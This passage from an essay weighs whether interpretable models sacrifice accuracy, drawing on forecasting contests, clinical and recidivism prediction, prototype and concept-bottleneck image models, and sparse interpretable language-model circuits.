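The same models can produce both figures. Suppose a simple method underestimates the sales of each of 100 products by one unit a day, and each product's sales also vary at random with a standard deviation of 5. For one product, the typical error is √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 units, and a more complex model that removes the bias lowers it to 5, a gain of 2 per cent. For the total, the biases add up to 100 units, while the random variations largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation of only 50. The typical error is √(100² + 50²) = 112, and removing the bias lowers it to 50, a gain of 55 per cent. The complex model corrects the same bias in both cases, but most of the error for a single product comes from random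 variation, which the correction doesn't reduce.

Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster at the software company SAP, thought the organisers had understated how well the simple method did. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021), he reports that Im's forecasts beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5 per cent of the series, and that exponential smoothing beat all five prize-winners on 19.3 per cent. He also doubts that Walmart is a typical retailer, because it keeps prices steady and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast with a simple formula. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues compared the Walmart series with those of two other grocers in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* and found only small differences. Even so, if Kolassa is right about promotions, the prize-winners' lead over exponential smoothing would be larger at other retailers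 than in M5.

Kolassa also questions how useful the extra accuracy is. If a shop will sell three units this week, a forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six. But if the product comes in packs of eight and the shelf is empty, the shop orders one pack either way. At one European retailer he works with, only 18 per cent of 929 products could be ordered singly.

M5 is still the best contest evidence that black boxes can win on business data. Entries built on LightGBM had already won two other forecasting contests, one on grocery sales and one on restaurant visitors, on Kaggle, the platform that hosted M5. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues therefore seem too hopeful when they argue, in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, that M5 was the first such win and may not be repeated.

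It is less clear how much of the 22.4 per cent difference was due to interpretability. Exponential smoothing used only the past sales of one series at a time, while Im's models also used prices, promotions and special events, and learned from many series at once. A GAM could have used all of that information too. Until a well-made GAM is entered in such a contest, it is not known whether one would finish near exponential smoothing or near the winner.

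Since 2024 the strongest new competitors have been time-series foundation models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos. Like their tabular counterparts, they are trained in advance, in this case on a huge collection of series. By 2025 such models ranked above classical statistical methods on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark from researchers at Salesforce. This would have surprised the entrants of M3, but a network that has already learned from millions of series no longer needs a long history of the one it forecasts. A public benchmark still gives weaker evidence than a contest about the future, because its test series already exist and a model's training data may include them or very similar ones.

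### Predicting children's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers were invited to predict how children and their households would be doing when the children were 15. The data came from a long-running American study of 4,242 families and included almost 13,000 variables, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers used half of the families as training data and held back three eighths for the final test.

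They scored the 160 teams by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of always predicting the training average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than the average. The best entry for material hardship reached about 0.23 and the best for grades about 0.19. For the other four outcomes, the best was around 0.05.

The baseline was a regression with four predictors that a sociologist had picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate. Salganik and colleagues also found that the teams' errors depended heavily on which family they were predicting and hardly at all on the method, and that every model predicted poorly when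 a family's circumstances changed unexpectedly.

With about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, complex models had little chance of detecting subtle patterns. A study of a million families might well find a larger gap in accuracy between complex and simple models. But because 160 teams tried, the contest is fairly convincing evidence that no method available at the time could have extracted much more from these data.

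### Logistic regression in the clinic

Medicine has few contests of this kind but many published comparisons. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) collected 71 studies that used both logistic regression and machine learning, usually trees, forests, neural networks or support vector machines, to predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes. They then judged whether each of the 282 comparisons in these studies was fair. They rated a comparison as at high risk of bias if, for example, researchers had selected variables differently for the two models or had not made clear how they validated them.

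To average the differences, they used log(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which spreads out values near 1.

| Comparisons | Number | Average advantage of machine learning (95% interval) | AUC of machine learning if logistic regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Machine learning had an advantage only in the doubtful comparisons, which fits Rudin's complaint about neglected baselines. But the interval for the fair comparisons is wide enough to allow an average advantage of about three points of AUC in either direction.

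The review also mostly covers small datasets. The median study had 1,250 patients and 8 events (such as deaths or diagnoses) for each candidate predictor. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg et al., 2014), an earlier simulation study, found that random forests, neural networks and support vector machines may need more than ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression before their performance stabilises. Half of the studies in the review had far fewer events than that. The review's result is therefore a good guide for a hospital with a thousand records but not for a health system with a million.

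Later reviews of particular conditions have somewhat revised earlier conclusions. Song and colleagues (2021) reviewed models that predict acute kidney injury and found that logistic regression and machine learning had similar AUCs on average, but that gradient boosting did better than logistic regression. This roughly matches the tabular benchmarks, because an average over all machine learning mixes boosted trees with much weaker methods. The average also compares different studies of different patients, which is less reliable than testing two models on the same patients. Logistic regression is also not the best interpretable model available, since GAMs recovered much of the accuracy it loses on the benchmarks.

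### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case history in this field comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided that it was too risky to use on patients.

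Their reason came from a rule-learning program trained on the same data, which had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that lowered these patients' risk. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, and it might have learned similar ones that the rules had not revealed.

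Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with GAMs fitted by boosting, the forerunners of today's EBMs. They used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and a much larger dataset on 30-day hospital readmission. The AUCs on the two datasets were as follows.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
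| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GAM with pair terms was the most accurate model for pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees for readmission. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but in this model the effect was a separate term that a doctor could see and then delete or redraw. The GAM showed similar effects for a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease, probably for the same reason.

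In the 1990s, the choice had looked like a trade-off between nine points of AUC and safety. Logistic regression scored 0.843 in the later study, so much of that gap may have come from how the earlier team prepared the data and fitted the model, rather than from interpretability. However, the two studies may not have tested on the same patients.

### Predicting arrest

COMPAS is a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested it on about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Its predictions of whether a defendant would be arrested within two years were correct in 65.4 per cent of cases. A linear model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was correct in 66.8 per cent, and a non-linear support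 vector machine with seven inputs was correct in 65.2 per cent.

Rudin offers an even shorter model for the same county, from CORELS, a program that searches for the best list of rules. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences,

and otherwise predicts none. She reports that its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. The search took less than a minute.

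The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about the trade-off than its fame suggests. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a machine-learning algorithm. It is secret, but Rudin herself concludes from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The support vector machine is a more relevant comparison, and it did no better than a linear classifier using two features. The optimised trees described earlier, with seven to nine leaves, reached 69 to 70 per cent accuracy on data from the same county, but researchers select defendants differently, which makes small gaps between studies hard to interpret.

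Rudin also argues that long questionnaires lower accuracy in practice. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models*, she counts 137 factors on a COMPAS survey, entered by hand. If a clerk gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or 75 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the rule list's three inputs. She cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole after someone miscalculated his score. The company that sells COMPAS has replied to Dressel and Farid that the risk score uses only six inputs, which would put the chance at about 6 per cent. Whichever count is right, a benchmark will not reflect this loss of accuracy if its records contain fewer errors than those a clerk enters.

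### A contest for explanations

In 2018 FICO ran a contest premised on the trade-off. It gave entrants the records of about 10,000 loan applicants and, as Rudin describes it, told them to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Instead of a black box, her team submitted a two-layer additive model, which groups the 23 columns into ten small scores and combines these into a final risk estimate. The team won a special recognition prize.

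| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's two-layer additive model | 73.8 | 0.806 |
| Best black box by accuracy (boosted trees) | 73 | – |
| Best black box by AUC (two-layer neural network) | – | 0.80 |
| IBM's model with six questions (first prize) | 71.8 | 0.62 |

All of these numbers come from Rudin's slides. FICO's judges assessed explanations, so the contest did not provide a neutral comparison of accuracy, and her team chose and tuned the black boxes that it beat. The result is best read as a tie. If the test set had about 2,000 applicants, the margin of error on each accuracy would be roughly two points.

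IBM's entry shows how much can depend on the metric, since it is only two points behind the leader in accuracy but hardly better than guessing in AUC. The low AUC may be partly an artefact, because when about half of the applicants default, as in these data, a yes-or-no rule that is right 72 per cent of the time would normally have an AUC of about 0.72 too. Still, six questions sort applicants into only a few groups, and a lender that sets interest rates by risk needs finer distinctions than one that only accepts or refuses.

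### Fires under New York

Rudin traces her views to a project that began in 2007. Her team had to predict which of the thousands of manholes in New York's underground electricity network would catch fire or explode. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. She writes that the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. In her later essay on Breiman, she adds that boosting and support vector machines did not improve on logistic regression.

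Showing the logistic regressions to power engineers did help. The engineers could tell when a weight made no sense, and their comments led the team to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. The team corrected these and refitted the models. According to Rudin, the improvement was significant, and the most accurate models at the end were sparse. This is the basis for her strongest claim, that in such projects more interpretability leads to more accuracy.

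### Does reading a model make it more accurate?

The mechanism is plausible, and the pneumonia case shows that it can reveal mistakes that no test score would. Kolassa expects the same in retail, where a system that makes millions of forecasts a day will get a few badly wrong, and someone has to find out why before shop managers stop trusting it.

The evidence that final accuracy rises is much weaker. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement in the manhole project, and no second team spent as many years working on the same data with a black-box model. Without such a comparison, one cannot separate the benefit of readable models from that of long conversations with engineers, which might have exposed many of the errors anyway.

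The argument is also incomplete, because anyone can train a black box on the corrected data. If boosted trees are two points more accurate than a GAM on clean records, using the GAM to help clean the records would raise the accuracy of both models but leave the two-point gap between them. Rudin partly accepts this, since she recommends using black boxes during a project to measure how much accuracy is attainable. The objection hardly matters in the manhole case, because there was no accuracy gap to close.

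People can also find data errors when using black-box models. Rudin's own article mentions a team that noticed its network for reading chest X-rays had picked up the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine used and therefore how ill the patient was likely to be. She says that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have made the problem impossible to miss, thereby conceding that post-hoc explanations can help reveal such errors. People can still miss mistakes in readable models. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting an absurd price.

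Correcting the error in the asthma case makes the measured accuracy worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and that 20 per cent would die without it. A model that predicts 5 per cent has an average squared error of 0.0475 on these patients. If a doctor corrects the prediction to 20 per cent, the error rises to 0.07, because everyone in the test set received the care. The corrected model is better for deciding whom to send home, but it does worse on the hospital's held-out records and would rank lower in a contest scored on them. Interpretability therefore improves accuracy here only if accuracy means correctly predicting the risk without intensive care, which the hospital has no data to check.

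I therefore think the debugging argument is a good reason to fit an interpretable model early in any project, but its claim about which model will be the most accurate at the end is unproven.

 

### What single cases can show

The COMPAS, FICO and manhole cases are each documented well enough to refute the claim that accuracy always requires a black box. Collecting more cases like these would not show how often an interpretable model will suffice, because they are not a random sample. Rudin worked on the manhole and FICO problems herself, and a team that tries a scorecard, finds it inadequate and switches to boosted trees has little reason to publish an article about it.

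The cases also come mostly from problems where nobody predicts well. The best models of rearrest are wrong about three times in ten, and the best models of default on FICO's data about one time in four. The best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge explained less than a quarter of the variation in any outcome, and Rudin calls the manhole data extremely noisy. Theory predicts small gaps between black boxes and interpretable models for such outcomes, and these studies found small gaps. In the M5 contest, black boxes barely beat a simple formula on the erratic sales of single products but beat it easily on totals, where most of the noise had cancelled out.

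## Interpretable models for images

Noise in loan and arrest records narrows the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, but there is little such noise in identifying a bird's species from a clear photograph. Images also lack columns with a fixed meaning. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a row of 150,528 numbers, and any one of them might describe a feather, a branch or the sky. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every number without changing the species. A scorecard that gives points for brown at a particular pixel would give them to a branch as readily as to a wing, and a decision tree with ten splits would use at most ten pixels. The tree would also explain little, because a birdwatcher could not interpret a rule about the brightness of pixel 31,408.

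An accurate image model needs features that combine many pixels, and deep networks learn better features than researchers have designed by hand. The two main designs for interpretable image models use a deep network to extract these features and constrain the computation that follows.

### Comparing patches with examples

A birdwatcher might justify an identification by pointing out that the bird's head and wing bars look like a clay-coloured sparrow's. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that justifies its classifications in the same way, and tests it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps.

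1. The early layers of an ordinary image network turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one region of the picture.
2. The network has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each is a list of the same length. For every prototype and every cell, it computes the squared distance d² between the two lists and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.
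3. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the picture.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights, adds them up for each species and chooses the species with the highest total.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity score of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head, and the wing had a score of 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. The model's last step is a scorecard that adds up points for these similarities.

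Training has three stages. The first adjusts the early layers and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and no patch close to those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of the same species, so that people can view each prototype as an image. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves confident correct predictions unchanged if the prototypes move only a little. The third refits the final weights and pushes the weights connecting each prototype to other species towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is not a sparrow, so it may be a woodpecker".

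They compared six image networks with and without the prototype layer, on photographs cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | Plain version, accuracy (%) | Prototype version, accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
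| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the other four. The best plain network was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the best prototype network. Adding up the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but combining plain networks usually makes them more accurate too. The combined model is also harder to follow, because it has thirty prototypes per species.

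### What a prototype stands for

When ProtoPNet matches a blue wing to a prototype of a blue wing, the match could depend on the colour, the feather pattern or the outline, and a single example does not show which. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, changed the design so that several patches illustrate each prototype. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the match probably depends on colour. They report accuracy comparable to the original designs. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a separate method for explaining what the prototypes respond to, which is in effect a post-hoc explanation of a model meant to be interpretable without one.

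Some prototypes have no single meaning. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows one that matches both a bird's head and its wing. It also compares several prototype networks by purity, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the patches that best match a prototype all show the same part of the bird. ProtoPNet had an accuracy of 79.2 per cent and an average purity of 0.44. Two later designs were more accurate but less pure, one with an accuracy of 85.5 per cent and a purity of 0.35, and the other with 82.2 per cent and 0.13. This could be a trade-off between accuracy and purity among prototype networks, but a few networks are not enough to establish one. In the paper's own network, splitting ten mixed prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

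Purity is a computed score, so it cannot show whether a person looking at a patch notices the property that the network uses. To test that, an experimenter would have to show people the prototypes and a new photograph and ask them to predict the similarities. The closest evidence is Hase and Bansal's mixed result for showing people similar known cases, but those cases were texts and records, where a person can at least read what a known case and a new one have in common.

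### Naming the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model avoids some of this ambiguity because people choose the concept names in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which a deep network g predicts a score for each concept, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and a smaller model f predicts the label from these scores alone. The output for image x is therefore f(g(x)). If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, they can correct that score and get a new prediction.

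Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the outcome, and there are three ways to do it. Independent training fits f to the true concepts and g to the images separately. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predicted scores. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing

(error on the label) + λ × (error on the concepts)

When λ is small, the learned concepts may depart from their intended meanings if that improves the network's predictions, and at λ = 0 the network is an ordinary black box.

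Koh and colleagues tested the design on the CUB bird photos, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical features. The X-ray task was to predict a four-level arthritis grade, scored by root-mean-square error.

| Model | Birds, wrong species (%) | Knees, error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 0.441 |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 16.2 | 0.425 |
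| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 0.435 |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck is as accurate as the standard network. Radiologists use the same clinical features to assign the grade, so the concepts contain nearly everything the task requires. The bottleneck also needed far fewer X-rays to match the standard network, as expected if the restriction lowers estimation error. On the birds, the joint bottleneck makes 2.4 more errors per hundred images than the standard network. The network in the second row is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same concept labels, and the joint bottleneck makes 3.7 more errors per hundred than that network. The bottlenecks trained in the two stricter ways make about eight more.

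### ImageNet and other large collections

Few image collections come with concept labels, so recent methods generate them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) starts from a trained black box and extracts candidate concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the black box's features as a longer list with few active entries. A commercial language model names each entry's concept from images that activate it, then marks whether the concept is present in about a thousand images. The researchers then train a bottleneck on these labels. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training images, this gave 2,648 concepts, and naming and labelling them cost about $420 at the paper's reported prices.

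They also limited how many concepts a decision may use. To count them, they multiplied each concept's score by its weight and took the largest results until these covered 95 per cent of the total. With an average of five concepts per decision, the bottleneck classified 72.2 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 76.2 per cent for the black box it came from. An earlier method had reached 62.2 per cent under the same limit. Compared with the black box, the bottleneck lost 3 points of accuracy on the CUB birds and 5 points of balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, on photographs of skin lesions.

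That black box was a ResNet-50, now an old network. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger network and reached 81.6 per cent on ImageNet, though it cites 84.0 per cent for an earlier method, LaBo. It gives no score on the full ImageNet for the same network without a bottleneck. On a subset of 100 classes, its best bottleneck model scored 96.1 per cent, and a plain classifier on the same features scored 96.6. Replacing the ResNet-50 features with the stronger ones raised the bottleneck model's accuracy by six points, so the choice of network mattered far more than the bottleneck did. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a method that equals its black-box teacher on most of six datasets and comes within two points on dogs and skin lesions.

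### Left and right in a mammogram

Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's five-year risk of developing breast cancer from her mammograms. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, suspected that Mirai relied on differences between the two breasts. When they replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even if the images showed a lesion that required action.

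They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around this finding. Both models pass the four standard views through the same kind of network, a ResNet-18. Mirai feeds the features into a transformer. AsymMirai subtracts the features of one breast from those of the other at each location. It then finds the window with the largest difference in each of the two pairs of views and averages the two differences. A radiologist can see the windows as boxes on the mammogram.

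| Cancer within | Women | Mirai, AUC | AsymMirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

All three differences are statistically significant, although Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar. At one year, AsymMirai ranks 21 in every 100 pairs wrongly, about 30 per cent more than Mirai's 16. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.92 at three years for 183 women in whom AsymMirai highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings. This figure cannot be compared with Mirai's result for all women, because it covers a small group chosen on the basis of AsymMirai's own output.

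The boxes revealed some false alarms. In one woman, the box marked an asymmetry caused by an implant that was missing from one view, and in another, it marked an asymmetry caused by poor positioning. Mirai also rated the second woman as high risk, but a doctor could not have learned why from its output.

Mirai's performance can drop by more than five points when the population changes. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, its concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, was between 0.76 and 0.81 on American, Swedish and Taiwanese test sets. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reported 0.63 in Mexican women. It is unknown whether AsymMirai would perform better in that population.

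### Information between the decimals

The accuracy of concept bottlenecks is open to a serious objection. Suppose that a network gives "curved beak" a score of 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another. A person reads both as yes, but the second stage can learn that 0.97 means the second species. This is concept leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

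I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the uncertainty about the label y, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the scores with their decimals. The difference is the information about the species that remains in the decimals once the yes-or-no answers are known. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a model tells odd digits from even ones with high accuracy through concepts that are uninformative about the answer.

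When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and separately with terms from Roman law, bottlenecks of a common type still classified over 85 per cent of images correctly on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. If the concept scores are W₁ times the image features, and the label scores are W₂ times the concept scores, then the label scores are W₂W₁ times the features. With enough concepts, W₂ can undo whatever W₁ did, so the concepts' names make no difference to accuracy.

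The bird results have a further weakness. Koh and colleagues cleaned the CUB attributes by majority vote, which gives every bird of a species the same concepts, even if its tail is outside the picture. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels match what annotators saw in the individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time. A network that reaches 95 per cent concept accuracy must therefore be inferring some attributes from the species, although it is supposed to do the reverse.

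They also trained classifiers on the annotators' own answers for each photograph. The best identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, while common bottleneck models exceed 70 per cent. The lower figure is not a strict ceiling, because only one annotator labelled each photograph and a network may detect finer gradations than yes and no. But in one popular variant, the concept embedding model, part of the extra accuracy comes from information outside the concept scores. Each concept has a hidden list of numbers as well as a visible score, and the model predicts the label from the lists. The model identified 76.9 per cent of the birds, but a classifier given only its visible scores identified 69.7 per cent. When both used labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5 and 52.2 per cent. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that concept embedding models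 were meant to ease the trade-off and may be less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models.

### What it costs to close the leaks

An obvious fix is a hard bottleneck, which rounds every score to yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that such models, by definition, cannot leak. But if every species has its own fixed combination of 112 answers, a network can recognise the species first and then fill in the answers. When Saralajew and colleagues tested an ordinary bottleneck, rounding the scores lowered the accuracy achievable from them by only 0.6 points with majority-vote labels and by 5 points with labels for individual photographs.

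Tapli and colleagues inserted a non-linear step before the concept scores, so that the model no longer reduces to a single linear classifier. Meaningless concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. With real concepts, the repaired model scored 82.3 per cent on the ImageNet subset, or 85.5 per cent when it also learned from a black box's outputs, compared with 91.3 per cent for the plain classifier. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the best repaired model scored 35.4 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for the plain classifier. Some leakage evidently remains, since a model with meaningless concepts still classifies about 60 per cent of images correctly among 100 classes.

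De Santis and colleagues propose another repair, which is to limit the number of concepts per decision. With three to five concepts, real concepts clearly outperformed random words on the birds. With ten or more, random words did about as well, so the extra accuracy at that setting is little evidence of the concepts' value. Even under the strict limit, random words did much better than chance.

The most drastic fix limits how much of the photograph each concept score can depend on. Saralajew and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores alone.

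| Region behind each score | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

With patches of 33 pixels, the accuracy is close to what the annotators' answers support. Leakage accounts for only part of the 29-point loss, since small patches also miss real shapes and patterns, and the networks differ in other ways. Small patches also did not guarantee that the network used the right part of the image. With majority-vote labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80 per cent of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18 per cent of the time, often because the network was using the head instead. Labels for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46 per cent. In the concept embedding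 model, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for tolerating some leakage. A list of concepts is often incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list may predict much worse. This is a reasonable defence of the models as tools, but it doesn't justify using their accuracy as evidence against the trade-off, because the accuracy gained through leakage comes from something people cannot read.

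### The readable part

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that although the final layer of a concept bottleneck is interpretable, "the concept prediction remains a black-box". The same holds for prototypes and for AsymMirai. A person can add up five concepts or compare a few similarities, so the last step can meet even Lipton's strictest standard, but the features that go into it come from a deep network with millions of weights. AsymMirai's boxes show a radiologist where the two breasts differ, but she has to guess how they differ because the model compares two lists of learned numbers.

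ProtoPNet and its plain counterpart are both deep networks, and they differ in their last layers. When they are equally accurate, that is good evidence that constraining those layers reduces accuracy little, but it is not evidence that the earlier layers, which people cannot follow, are unnecessary. When a model reports a named concept, such as a bone spur, a radiologist can look at the X-ray and see whether the spur is there. But the concept, its score and the final sum would all look right even if the network had correctly reported the spur because of the word "portable" printed on the image.

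## Interpretability and capability in language models

The claim that complexity buys accuracy has its best support in language models. A language model reads text as tokens and predicts the next one. The usual measure of its accuracy is the loss on new text, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means a typical probability of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, and a loss of 2.5 means about 8 per cent. For a given design and training method, the loss roughly follows

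L(P, D) = L∞ + A / P^α + B / D^β

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five constants to a series of training runs. L∞ is the loss that would remain at any scale, since even a perfect model cannot know exactly what a writer will put next. The term with P behaves like an approximation error and shrinks as the network grows. The term with D behaves like an estimation error and shrinks with more text. If α were 0.3, a network ten times as large would have half the approximation error. Because developers can train on trillions of tokens, even a huge network has a small estimation error, so noise in the outcome does little to help small models.

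Guide Labs, a company that builds language models meant to be interpretable, published fits of loss against compute in its June 2026 report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For ordinary next-token models, ten times as much compute lowered the best loss by about 13 per cent, and the best model for the larger budget had about 3.4 times as many weights.

These fits compare large networks with small ones of the same design, so they do not rule out an accurate, readable model of another kind. The most readable language model is a table that lists, for each token, the probability of every possible successor. Gao and colleagues build such a table into their networks because it is easy to interpret. Their vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has 2,048 rows. A table based on the last two tokens would need 4.2 million rows, and one based on the last three would need 8.6 billion.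 Even the three-token table could not be used to determine whether a string that opened ten tokens earlier needs a single or a double closing quotation mark.

No known small, readable model matches large networks on open-ended tasks such as answering questions or writing programs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers have therefore turned to the more modest question of how much of a network they can make readable and what they must give up to do so.

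### Networks made mostly of zeros

Gao's team, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, called channels. Most of the team's networks had 2,048 channels. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and neurons transform the numbers within a list. In an ordinary, "dense" network, every neuron reads and writes all the channels. The team wanted each neuron to use only a few, to discourage the network from spreading concepts over many channels, as in superposition.

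After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, so the network starts dense and becomes sparse. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the network chooses between two continuations of some code. It may have to:

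- close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it
- end a row of a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested
- follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set, or "+=" if it is a string
- put a colon after "while True" but not after "return True".

For each task, another program searches for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. The program switches off as many neurons and channels as it can, by fixing each at its average value, while holding the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The researchers measure interpretability by the number of connections left, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse network were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense network with the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers switched off only the circuit,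 performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows.

1. Early in the network, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.
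3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

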